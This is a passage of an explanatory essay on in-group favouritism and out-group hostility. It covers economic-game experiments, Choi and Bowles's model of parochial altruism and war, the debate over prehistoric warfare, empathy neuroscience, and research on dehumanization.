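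People also favour some foreigners over others. In a 25-nation experiment described in University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026), people were more generous to foreigners whose culture was more similar to their own, or whose nation had a similar stereotype. This is compatible with the 42-nation study's finding that cultural distance didn't matter, because Romano and colleagues tested whether culturally distant nations have different amounts of favouritism. Those nations could have the same amount even if people everywhere prefer foreigners who resemble them.

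Favouritism can also change within a few months. Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026) compared two nationally representative American samples, one from before the COVID-19 pandemic and one from its onset. White, Black and Hispanic participants played trust games for real money. The extra trust participants placed in their own group fell by about half, although some theories predict that a deadly epidemic makes people more parochial. White and left-leaning participants accounted for most of the fall, while Black and Hispanic participants showed significant favouritism in both samples. American politics in those months may have contributed as much to the change as the disease did.

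Bias towards a minimal group may not be a weaker form of bias towards a nation or a family. To test this, Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, set out to compare bias towards a minimal group, a first cousin and a compatriot among more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. If the three biases turn out to be unrelated, Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys will be weaker evidence about nationalism than textbooks suggest.

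### Helping one's group without harming another

In a prisoner's dilemma, even with a neutral partner for comparison, people can hurt an outsider only by refusing to help. The two-pool game of 2008, introduced in the first section, gives them another way. A typical version has two groups of three people. A contribution costs the player 2 units and pays 1 unit to each member of her group, including herself. The table shows the overall effect of each choice.

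| Choice | The player | Each of her two teammates | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribute to the peaceful pool | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Contribute to the harmful pool | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A player who values each teammate's money more than half as much as her own will want to contribute to one of the pools. An older version of the game had only the harmful pool, and adding the peaceful one reduces conflict between groups that play repeatedly.

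As the first section reported, people in more than twenty experiments contributed more to the peaceful pool than to the harmful one. A player who gave outsiders no weight would have no reason to prefer either pool, so this general preference suggests that people either care a little about outsiders or follow a rule against pointless harm.

### Two communities in Colombia

Players in laboratory experiments usually know nothing about each other except a label. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, instead studied neighbours in two rural Colombian communities, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the Emberá, an Indigenous people. In both communities, the Afrocolombian households in the sample had on average nearly four times the wealth of the Emberá households.

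Ross and Pisor showed each participant photographs of all the adults in the community and had them play three games for real money. In the first, participants could place coins on anyone's photograph, including their own. In the second, a coin already lay on each photograph, and they could take it or leave it. In the third, they could pay 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 pesos of someone else's earnings. Under the formula, paying to do this to an outsider is worthwhile only if γ is below −0.25. In all, 230 people played, and the three games together were worth an average of about $35 per person.

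In both communities, both ethnic groups gave more to their own members in the first game. This remained true after Ross and Pisor accounted for kinship, marriage, wealth and how much food people had, so the favouritism was not just a side effect of people's relatives belonging to the same ethnic group.

In the taking game, both inland groups took more often from the other group than from their own. On the coast, only the Emberá did. Coastal Afrocolombians, if anything, left more coins for the Emberá than for their own group, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for wealth and hunger, which suggests that they were responding to need. In daily life, they also shared food and money with Emberá neighbours about as readily as with other Afrocolombians, whereas inland Afrocolombians favoured their own group.

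Few people paid to destroy anyone's money. The median participant in each community spent nothing on it, and those who did spend showed no clear tendency to target the other ethnic group. This matches laboratory evidence that favouritism is common and costly hostility is rare, although these participants were neighbours who had to go on living together.

Ross and Pisor attribute the difference between the two communities to perceived need. People in both places said that one should take from those who can afford it and spare those who can't. On the coast, everyone agreed that the Emberá were poorer. Inland, many Afrocolombians wrongly thought that their Emberá neighbours were as well off as the Emberá on a nearby reservation. The same rule therefore led to generosity across ethnic lines only on the coast. Similarly, in rural Bangladesh and Indonesia, a recipient's poverty predicted giving.

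This explanation is plausible, but two communities can't establish it. The inland one is also on an ethnic boundary, in a district where the two groups are closer in number and power, and some theories predict more parochialism under those conditions. The evidence about what inland Afrocolombians believed comes largely from informal conversations, and the two samples combined included only 49 Emberá adults. Still, the study shows that people who favour their own group in one situation may not do so in another, even with the same neighbours.

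### When favouritism becomes hostility

The inland community showed signs of resentment. Emberá participants often said that they had taken coins from people, mostly Afrocolombians, who had refused to help them when they were hungry. Being passed over may therefore give outsiders a grievance, even if those who passed them over meant no harm.

Rivalry alone does not seem to make people less cooperative. *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation in a dynamic intergroup context* (2025) studied professional volleyball players in Israel and found that reminders of conflict between teams did not affect how much players cooperated with members of other teams. Professional athletes may be unusually good at setting rivalry aside after a match, so this result may not extend to groups with more at stake.

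In *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, Weisel and Zultan varied whether the threat in an experimental conflict seemed to be directed at groups or at individuals. When people believed their group was under threat, they were more willing to do what was good for it and join the conflict. In other experiments that De Dreu and colleagues review, small groups could strike first at another group that might attack them, and did so more out of fear than spite. Such an attack counts as out-group hostility, but the attackers may fear the outsiders without bearing them ill will.

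Hostility can also bring status. De Dreu and colleagues describe experiments in which people rewarded group members who were aggressive towards outsiders, and elected as leaders those who had paid to harm outsiders. A player in the two-pool game might therefore use the harmful pool to show her loyalty. Not all hostility fits this pattern, though. In one study, male football fans received offers of money from supporters of a rival team. Fans with more testosterone were more likely to reject the offers, even fair ones, and so gave up money to deny some to a rival.

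People also attack for gain, and scarcity makes this more likely. In one set of contests, members of one group could spend money on a joint attack and members of the other on defence. The experimenters sometimes added a risk that players would lose whatever they had not spent. Under this risk, players reported more stress, and attacks became stronger and succeeded more often. Defenders faced the same risk but did not spend more, which suggests that attackers were not spending more simply because they might lose the money anyway.

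## How evolution could have linked generosity to hostility

Sharing with unrelated members of one's group lowers a person's chances of surviving and reproducing, and so does fighting the group's enemies. A gene for either behaviour should therefore become rarer over the generations. Darwin suggested that these behaviours could still spread because a tribe with many brave and sympathetic members, ready to defend one another, would defeat other tribes and spread.

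In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated this idea on a computer. Earlier researchers had assumed in their models that groups fight, whereas Choi and Bowles also tried to explain why. They concluded that neither generosity nor hostility would have survived alone among early humans, but that the two could have evolved together.

### Four kinds of agent

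The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents, with each group representing one generation in an alliance of about three hunter-gatherer bands. Each agent has two genes, one that makes it altruistic or selfish and one that makes it parochial or tolerant. "Parochial" here means hostile to other groups, so the model is about parochial altruism in the strict sense.

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, shared equally among all 26 members of its group. Its own share is less than 0.001, so it loses about 0.009 while the group as a whole gains. When two groups meet without hostility, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 from every tolerant agent in the other group, and parochial agents gain nothing.

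Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant agents aren't hostile to the other group, and selfish parochial agents are hostile but won't risk their lives for anyone. Within each group, agents that are both selfish and tolerant do best, since they benefit from what the altruists provide, trade with outsiders and stay out of battle. Every agent starts out selfish and tolerant, and the other types first appear through rare mutations.

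### One encounter between two groups

Each generation, every group meets another. Suppose 30% of the first group are tolerant and 60% are parochial altruists, while 70% of the second are tolerant and 20% are parochial altruists. The remaining 10% of each group are parochial but selfish. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, which Choi and Bowles published with the paper, gives the rules for what happens next.

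1. The probability of a peaceful meeting is the product of the two tolerant shares, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability of hostility is therefore 0.79.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two shares of parochial altruists, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Evenly matched groups thus seldom fight. The overall probability of war is 0.79 × 0.4, or about 0.32.
3. The group with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap, which is 0.7. Otherwise the war is a draw.
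4. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14, so the first group loses about two of its 16 or so fighters. If the second group is defeated, each of its remaining members dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap. Here that is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so nobody survives.
5. Children of the winning group's survivors replace the dead on both sides.

Each child inherits each gene from one of two randomly chosen parents. If the tolerant members of the first group are all selfish, about 47% of the children who take over the second group's land will be parochial altruists, compared with 20% of the people they replace. The share within the winning group falls from 60% to about 56%, because fighters died and not all their replacements are fighters. But the share across both groups rises from 40% to about 51%.

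Afterwards, agents in each group reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, which favours the selfish and tolerant. A quarter of each group then moves to randomly chosen groups, which makes the groups more alike.

### Peaceful traders and generous warriors

Choi and Bowles ran the simulation for 50,000 generations at a time. The population spent most of its time in one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
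|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agents | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial agents | about 15% | about 85% |
| Agents who are both | 4% | about 67% |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | about 75% |

Each state tends to sustain itself. When most agents are selfish and tolerant, trade is profitable and war is rare, so a parochial altruist gives up a lot and seldom helps win a war. Tolerance earns little when most agents are parochial altruists, because few neighbours will trade, and groups with too few fighters risk being destroyed.

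Most groups in the warlike state are evenly matched, and war kills only about 3.6% of the population each generation. Wars are most frequent when 40 to 70% of agents are parochial altruists, because groups then differ more. The population rarely switches between the two states, but a switch can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

In the model, tolerant altruists never become common because they contribute to their group's shared benefits but don't defend it. Selfish parochial agents don't either, because they give up trade with outsiders without fighting. Generosity and hostility therefore become common only together. But because children inherit the genes for the two traits separately, the most generous members of a group need not be the most hostile. The finding that generous people often divide money more evenly between insiders and outsiders does not by itself refute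 the model.

### Favouritism without war

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a different model in 2006, in which favouritism evolves without any fighting. Their agents live on a grid, and each has a visible tag, such as a colour. Each agent also has one inherited rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours. Helping reduces the helper's chance of reproducing and raises the neighbour's chance by more. Children usually inherit their parent's colour and rules, and they settle next to the parent.

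Agents that help only their own colour come to dominate. Neighbours are often relatives, so selection can favour helping them under Hamilton's rule, and where two families meet, colour is a rough guide to who is related. These agents withhold help from outsiders but never sacrifice anything to harm them. They resemble most participants in the previous section's experiments more closely than Choi and Bowles's warriors do.

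In this model at least, favouritism accompanies cooperation but isn't necessary for it. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that agents cooperate even more when the model has no groups. The results also depend on what the model assumes about geography. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) traced the cooperation to children living near their parents rather than to the visible tags.

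Both models can produce agents that favour their own group, so observing that real people do the same doesn't establish which history is correct, or whether either is. A simulation shows that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, and which facts matter. In Choi and Bowles's model, for example, larger groups or more migration lead to fewer parochial altruists. But a simulation cannot show that its assumptions were true of our ancestors. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence that their two genes exist, and argue only that a genetic tendency towards war, if there is one, could have evolved in this way.

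### How deadly was ancient war?

Whether evolution could have linked generosity to hostility in practice depends partly on how many people died in wars. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) compiles estimates of the share of deaths caused by war from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources. The average was 14%, and the estimates ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia.

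Bowles then calculated how costly an altruistic trait could be and still spread because it helps groups win wars:

c* = 2kλ × (F / (1 − F) + 1/n)

Here c* is the largest loss of offspring the trait can cause and still spread, roughly as a fraction of the children the altruist would otherwise have, and k is the probability that a group fights a war to the finish in a given generation. Half the groups in such wars lose, so Bowles estimated k as twice the share of deaths due to war. λ measures how much a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning, F is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is group size.

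War caused about 10% of deaths among the Tiwi of northern Australia, so k is 0.2. With λ = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26, c* is about 0.064. Altruism could therefore spread even if it reduced an altruist's expected number of children by about 6%. For the Anbara, also in northern Australia, war caused only about 4.5% of deaths, and c* is 0.029. A loss of 3% is still substantial, because without competition between groups it would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

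The value of λ is the weakest part of this calculation, because the result is proportional to it and Bowles says that nobody can estimate it for hunter-gatherers. If λ were 0.5, the figure for the Tiwi would fall to 0.016. The calculation also converts all war deaths into an equivalent number of wars that destroy the losing group. If a band that loses a few men in a raid replaces them with its own children, those deaths will do much less to spread the winners' genes.

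The death rates are disputed. Bowles concedes that researchers may be more likely to publish evidence of violent deaths than of peaceful ones, and that many foragers did not bury their dead. *Pinker's List* (2013) criticises a widely used set of estimates for exaggerating prehistoric war. But researchers who rely on skeletons can also underestimate violence, because many wounds miss bone. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated in the nineteenth century involved a bone.

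Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, searched early, high-quality ethnographies of 21 nomadic forager societies for every killing they described. They found 148 lethal events. Where the numbers of killers and victims were clear, 55% of events involved one of each. Only 50 were disputes between groups, and 38 of those took place among the Tiwi. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the events were homicides, often over personal quarrels, and a minority were war.

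Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that his argument depends on the share of all deaths that came from fighting between groups, whereas Fry and Soderberg had measured the share of killings. The Tiwi are exceptionally warlike in their data but below average in his. He also objected to their treatment of motives, arguing that if several members of one group kill a member of another, the effect on the two groups is the same whether the killers wanted land or revenge.

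The sample has problems too. Bowles points out that it excludes settled foragers, who fought a great deal in some regions, and that all 21 societies lived under at least the nominal authority of a state, which probably suppressed raiding. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, adds that Fry and Söderberg left out accounts of war without a clear death count, so they recorded no war among the Slave, a North American people, even though their source describes past wars. According to Glowacki, most documented hunter-gatherer societies had war at least occasionally, and small-scale war is older than farming.

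On balance, the claim that our ancestors had some war is solid, even though the 14% average is shaky. Far less than 14% is enough to sustain the warlike state in Choi and Bowles's model. It is harder to tell whether the generous were the ones who fought, and whether their groups won because of it.

### Did altruists do the fighting?

In the model, a warrior would have more children if he stopped fighting, even allowing for the greater risk that his group would lose. Real warriors may have been better rewarded. In accounts of small-scale societies, Glowacki and Wrangham (2013) found that societies offering warriors more kinds of benefits had higher death rates from conflict. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people may fight for status or other rewards. If so, victory in war would spread ambition or a taste for risk at least as much as generosity.

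*The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014) reviews these models and finds that their simplifying assumptions limit how much they can explain. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation of Choi and Bowles's model implausible. They consider a cultural interpretation more promising, in which people's preferences change with experience of conflict, within a lifetime or over a few generations.

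Böhm and colleagues tested parts of this cultural version. In one study, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs could keep some money or spend it to help fellow fans at the rivals' expense. Fans who were generous to their own side spent more, as did those who more strongly favoured insiders over outsiders. This supports the assumption that both traits contribute to conflict.

In a second study, 425 Democrats and Republicans played the two-pool game, which also let them help their own side peacefully. Generosity was about four times as strongly related to peaceful contributions as to harmful ones. Generous people may therefore join conflicts mainly when they have no other way to help their group.

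The evidence that conflict increases both traits is weaker. Nyangatom living near the border were more generous to their own group than those living inland, but no more parochial. The Americans in the group-pairing study favoured insiders more when they saw more conflict, but they were no more generous. The model predicts that the two traits should rise together, and they did not in either study, although neither study could randomly assign people to live with conflict.

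Cultural evolution might strengthen the effects of war, because groups usually differ more in their customs than in their genes. It would also make the link between generosity and hostility easier to break. Choi and Bowles say that a model of present-day behaviour would have to include cultural learning, because teaching and other social experience can redirect or override parochialism.

Other theories explain human cooperation without giving war a central role. One is reciprocity, which has some support from the laboratory. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two more, the need to raise children together and the need to find food together. These pressures could have made people generous towards those they depended on without making them hostile towards anyone else. Evidence for these theories does not rule out some selection through war, because the two are compatible.

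### Peace between groups

Chimpanzees raid neighbouring groups, kill their members and sometimes take their land. Bonobos are just as closely related to humans, but they can cooperate with members of other groups. Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, studied neighbouring groups at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*, the groups met nearly 100 times and spent a fifth of the two-year study together. About 10% of grooming, 15% of alliances against a third individual and 6% of food sharing was between members of different groups.

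Bonobos that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with outsiders. Surbeck explains in Popular Science's *Wild bonobos show surprising signs of cooperation between groups* that they preferred outsiders who were likely to return the favour. Reciprocity can therefore extend cooperation to outsiders as well as confine it to the group.

Glowacki notes that 15% of encounters between bonobo groups at Kokolopori caused injuries, although researchers have never reported a killing. Bonobos are also not obviously a better guide to our ancestors than chimpanzees are. In *Good neighbors* (2023), Joan Silk points out that chimpanzees are closer to humans in some respects, including their hunting, their use of tools and the bonds between males. Humans last shared an ancestor with either species at least six million years ago, so social behaviour has had plenty of time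 to change. Bonobos do show, however, that an ape can live in distinct groups and still cooperate with other groups.

Hunter-gatherers also had good reasons to get on with neighbouring groups. Those that did could trade, sometimes over long distances, and turn to each other for help in a bad year. They could also use land that hostile groups would have left empty as a buffer. Choi and Bowles include such gains in their model, which is why its peaceful state is stable. Glowacki concludes that cooperation between groups, like small-scale war, is part of our evolutionary past.

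If so, the same people probably had both allies and enemies among their neighbours, and an ally could become an enemy after a drought or a killing. In Choi and Bowles's model, an agent is hostile to every other group or to none, and its attitude is fixed. A person who could tell friendly groups from dangerous ones would have kept the benefits of trade and still been ready to fight. Selection may therefore have favoured the ability to adjust one's attitude to each group over any fixed degree of hostility to outsiders.

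## How sympathy for outsiders is weakened or reversed

If people can adjust their attitude to each group, seeing someone in pain should lead them to help in some cases and not in others. Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, tested this with football fans. Each participant watched a fan of their own team or a rival team experience pain, and could then reduce that fan's pain by accepting some pain too.

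The researchers measured brain activity while participants watched. Activity in the anterior insula, which responds both to one's own pain and to other people's, best predicted helping a fellow fan. Participants who reported more concern for the fellow fan also helped more. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to rewards, best predicted refusing to help a rival. Participants who thought badly of the rival also helped less.

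Hein and colleagues describe the nucleus accumbens response as an antagonistic signal that makes helping less likely. Participants who refused to help may have enjoyed watching the rival suffer, but the nucleus accumbens takes part in many kinds of learning and motivation, so its activity doesn't prove that anyone felt pleasure. The result does suggest that refusing to help an outsider can involve more than a weak form of the concern people feel for insiders. If weak concern were the whole explanation, a weak response in the insula should have been the best predictor of refusal.

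### Pain, failure and familiarity

*The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (Decety, 2025) reviews other evidence that the brain's response to suffering depends on who is suffering. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, another region involved in pain, respond more strongly when people imagine a loved one in pain than when they imagine a stranger in pain. Like generosity in the discounting task, this response weakens with social distance even when there is no rival group.

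People also respond more strongly to the pain of someone from their own ethnic group. Researchers scanned the brains of Chinese students who had moved to Australia between six months and five years earlier. Their brains responded more strongly to videos of people of their own race in pain, but this bias was smaller among students who had more contact with other ethnic groups. Contact may have reduced the bias, or students who were less biased to begin with may have sought more contact.

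More direct evidence comes from Mina Cikara and Susan Fiske, who found that people reported pleasure when a rival failed, and that activity in the brain's reward system rose with the amount of pleasure. This makes it more plausible that the football fans' response was also a kind of pleasure. However, a rival's failure often helps one's own side, whereas a rival fan's pain in a laboratory doesn't help anyone, so someone can be glad that the other team missed a penalty without wanting its players to suffer.

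The hormone oxytocin may contribute to this selectivity. Prairie voles groom and lick a distressed vole only if they already know it, and blocking oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex stops them from doing so. These experiments only weakly support the popular claim that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, because they compared familiar animals with strangers, and a stranger can belong to one's own group.

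### A circuit for compassion and spite

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that could supply the innate social reward in Byrnes's account of learned wants. When a man notices a woman he knows, for example, the circuit would work as follows.

1. Innate detectors respond to signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". Learned predictors can also switch it on, so the man can feel sympathy for someone who isn't there.
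2. The signal briefly draws his attention away from his own bodily feelings. Predictors that learned from his own pleasure and pain now respond to his thoughts about the woman. For a fraction of a second, their output reflects how she seems to feel.
3. An innate setting marks her as a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her apparent pleasure gives him a reward and her apparent pain gives him displeasure. If she is an enemy, the effects are reversed.
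4. Noticing her also causes a brief jump in arousal, which is larger if the encounter matters more to him. This makes the reward or displeasure stronger. He may feel equally friendly towards his boss and his neighbour but react more to his boss's moods.

Byrnes thinks lasting sympathy needs a dedicated circuit of this kind, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that empathy can arise as a by-product of learning.

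Leaving out some complications, one can summarise the last two steps as

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is how important she seems, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Suppose severe pain has a p of −10. If she is an important friend with an a of 0.8, her pain produces a reward of −8, which is strong displeasure. The same pain produces only −0.5 if she is an unimportant acquaintance with an a of 0.05, and +8 if she is an equally important enemy. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how out-group neglect could result from a low value of a, and out-group hate from a negative f.

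The friend-or-enemy setting probably depends partly on experience. If good things tend to happen when someone is around, the setting shifts towards friend. Byrnes also thinks the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves to a different aspect of the same person. A soldier could thus feel compassion for an enemy while looking at his wound.

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four streams of reward, based on the friend-or-enemy setting and whether the other person is thinking about the man at the time.

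| | She is not thinking about him | She is thinking about him |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: he wants her to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: he wants her to like and admire him |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: he wants her to suffer | Provocation Reward: he wants to pick a fight with her |

Approval Reward can support kindness, because people tend to admire it, but also cruelty, if a person's friends admire that instead. This could help explain the experiments in which people rewarded members of their own group who were aggressive towards outsiders.

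### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering, or respond too weakly.

The simplest way to lose sympathy for an outsider is not to think about them. There is good evidence that attention affects sympathy. In one experiment that Decety describes, people felt less empathy for a child in need when photographs of other children appeared beside the child's. In another, people offered about as much money to save one child as to save eight, but far more for the one child once they had seen her name, age and picture. Because people see their relatives and neighbours every day, most outsiders could get less attention, and therefore less sympathy, even if nobody disliked them.

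People can also think about someone without feeling that he is a person. They may look at a deformity instead of his face, or think of him as a machine that does its tasks without wanting anything.

People may see an outsider as an enemy, in which case they take pleasure in his suffering. They may also feel that he is unimportant, which reduces their sympathy without eliminating it.

Finally, people may wrongly believe that an outsider is doing well. The man with a hundred dollars might sympathize deeply with pigs in pain but assume that the ones on the nearby farm are comfortable.

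People can also feel sympathy for things that do not warrant it. Byrnes gives the examples of someone trying to improve the welfare of teddy bears and the engineer Blake Lemoine trying to help LaMDA, a Google language model.

### Why sympathy rewards looking away

When a man sees a friend suffer, Sympathy Reward makes the experience unpleasant. He can end the unpleasantness by relieving his friend's suffering or by making his own sympathy stop. To stop his sympathy, he might leave the room, think about something else, or persuade himself that his friend is fine or brought the suffering on himself. These are often easier than helping.

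According to Decety, people who become very distressed by someone else's distress sometimes withdraw, or help only to make themselves feel better. But some distress seems necessary for helping, since rats will free a trapped cage mate but stop doing so when given a drug that reduces anxiety. The same unpleasant feeling may therefore motivate either helping or avoidance, depending on which is easier.

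Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they do so partly because of Approval Reward, since they enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Anxiety can also force their attention back to the problem, and love and a general interest in other people may help too.

These counterweights seem much weaker for outsiders. Nobody the man knows will notice if he skips a report about a distant famine, and he is unlikely to love anyone there. He can also avoid the foreigner more easily than his brother, whom he will see at Christmas. If Byrnes is right, a reward for other people's happiness could leave a person with narrow concern even if it applied equally to everyone, because the person would learn to avoid whichever suffering was easiest to avoid.

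Blame may also weaken sympathy for outsiders. People often condemn someone who gets involved in a problem without solving it, while ignoring those who never got involved. Byrnes suggests that they are judging how sympathetic a person is, which is easier when that person is face to face with someone suffering. For example, a man who spends ten minutes with a homeless person and then leaves looks callous, but observers have no basis for judging a man who took another street.

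### How much of this is conjecture

In experiments, people respond differently to the suffering of insiders and outsiders, attention affects sympathy, and distress can make people withdraw. These experiments do not establish that Byrnes's circuit produces the effects. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors, and fairly confident about the brief reading of other people's feelings. He describes the specific social drives he builds from them as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

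Experiments on rats fit part of the proposal. Rats free trapped rats only when they feel friendly towards them, as expected if a friend-or-enemy parameter controlled sympathy. But Byrnes points out a simpler explanation, that rats may find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to hurt rats they hate. He also does not know which neurons set the parameter, though he suspects they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus.

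The proposal is also hard to test on people. A reader suggested measuring people's facial muscles while prompting them to switch between admiring and condemning the same person. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain almost any result, because researchers cannot tell what a participant is thinking or how facial expressions correspond to the innate settings. For the same reason, the experiments on football fans are only weak evidence for the circuit. Studies of neurons may be more informative. Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem cells that detect faces and then examining every group of cells they connect to.

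### Seeing people as less than human

One of Byrnes's five failures, not registering someone as a person, resembles what psychologists call dehumanization, which means seeing or treating people as less than fully human. Researchers disagree about what that involves and have measured it in several ways.

Nick Haslam proposed in 2006 that dehumanization takes two forms. He and his colleagues had asked participants to rate 80 personality traits to find out what people think makes someone human. Some traits, such as civility, rationality and maturity, seemed to distinguish humans from other animals. In animalistic dehumanization, people see a group as lacking these traits, so it appears coarse, irrational and childlike. Other traits, such as warmth, emotional responsiveness and depth, seemed central to human nature. In mechanistic dehumanization, people see a group as lacking these, so it appears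 cold, rigid and passive, like a robot. In one later study, Italians seemed to dehumanize Haitians in the first way and Japanese people in the second, and both forms appeared to make them less willing to help after earthquakes in those countries.

Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced a much blunter measure in 2015. They showed participants the "ascent of man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor on four legs to an upright human, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how evolved various groups were. Americans rated Arabs and Muslims as significantly less evolved than Americans. Those who rated Arabs lower also supported Arab immigration less and were more willing to endorse harming Arabs.

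In a 2006 brain-imaging study of dehumanization, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske reported that the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about other minds, responded less to pictures of homeless people and drug addicts than to pictures of the participants' own group. They concluded that people sometimes fail to consider that members of such groups have minds. But a weaker response in one region is indirect evidence of this, and it might also mean that participants thought about these people's minds only briefly.

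### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argued that dehumanization makes people more willing to harm others for gain, but not to harm people they believe deserve to suffer. Those who harm for gain would be content to get what they want without hurting anyone, so violence should be easier for them if dehumanization removes their sympathy. Only a being with a mind can deserve punishment or understand it, so people who want to punish have no reason to deny that their victims have minds.

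In an online survey, Rai and colleagues asked 187 Americans how much various victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate. People who saw less of these human capacities in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments, with a correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval. How human people considered murderers and enemy soldiers did not predict whether they approved of killing them (−0.01). Because these practices differ in many ways, the researchers ran a second survey only about drone strikes. People who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more likely to approve of strikes that would kill them by accident (−0.34), but seeing less humanity in terrorists did not predict approval of strikes on terrorists.

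A third study was an experiment in which participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read his name (John), his age (29) and a few of his personality traits, while others read only that he was a man. Willingness to break his thumb, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| Reason | "John" | "A man" |
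|---|---|---|
| For money | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| As punishment | 4.13 | 4.04 |

The description made a difference only when the motive was money. But the most important comparison is between its effects under the two motives, and the evidence that these differed was weak (p = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also makes him anonymous more than it dehumanizes him. Participants may have spared John because a few details made him seem like an individual, as De Dreu suggested about partners in trust games, without denying that the other man had a mind.

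The last two experiments tested the reverse effect, whether imagining violence changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated him as less human than participants who imagined no harm, but those who imagined doing it to punish an evil stranger did not. When the evil stranger was asleep, imagining the punishment made participants attribute more of a mind to him.

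Byrnes's circuit would produce the same pattern. If the man doesn't register someone as a person, the friend-or-enemy setting would have no effect, and he would feel neither sympathy nor pleasure at that person's pain. Dehumanization would then make people indifferent, while hatred would require them to recognise that their enemies can suffer. Rai and colleagues similarly suggest that Nazi propaganda comparing Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy rather than increased officials' hatred.

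*Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* supports the link between denying that animals have feelings and harming them for gain. Participants who came to see animals as more able to feel were less inclined towards violence against them. This support is indirect because the estimates of the experiment's total effect on these inclinations did not rule out zero.

Critics objected that Rai and colleagues had defined dehumanization too narrowly. *Reply to Fincher et al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018) defended the narrow definition as a strength, arguing that broader definitions are vague. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) used a broader measure and found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards criminals also dehumanized them more, with correlations between about 0.2 and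 0.4. However, its questions included whether the offender lacked self-restraint "like an animal", and angry people might agree with that because it is an insult.

### Is it only dislike?

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) argues that people rarely see outsiders as less than human and that researchers have often mistaken other kinds of hostility for dehumanization.

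Some of her challenges concern language. Comparing people to animals is not always an insult, since sports teams call themselves the Bulls and American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their flag. Propaganda that compares people to animals also describes them in ways that fit only humans. For example, the Nazi texts that called Jews parasites also called them swindlers and traitors. Experiments have found that White Americans associate Black Americans with apes, but mental associations do not establish what people believe. A laboratory rat, for example, can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.

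Another challenge is that people who despise drug addicts often call them greedy and weak-willed, which are claims about their minds. Haslam's lists of human traits also consist mostly of virtues, though spite, jealousy and dishonesty are just as human. Over suspects that Haslam's participants would have mentioned these vices if he had asked them how humans differ from angels. If vices count as human traits, people might think worse of outsiders than of insiders while still seeing them as at least as human.

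Over also doubts that seeing someone as less than human leads to harm. Parents adore babies without thinking them rational or refined, and many people treat their pets better than they treat strangers. Perpetrators of atrocities often humiliate their victims or make them watch others die, which makes sense only if the victims can understand what is happening. She thinks propagandists compare people to animals because the comparison expresses several insults at once. Calling people lice implies that they are dangerous, dirty, low in status and all alike.

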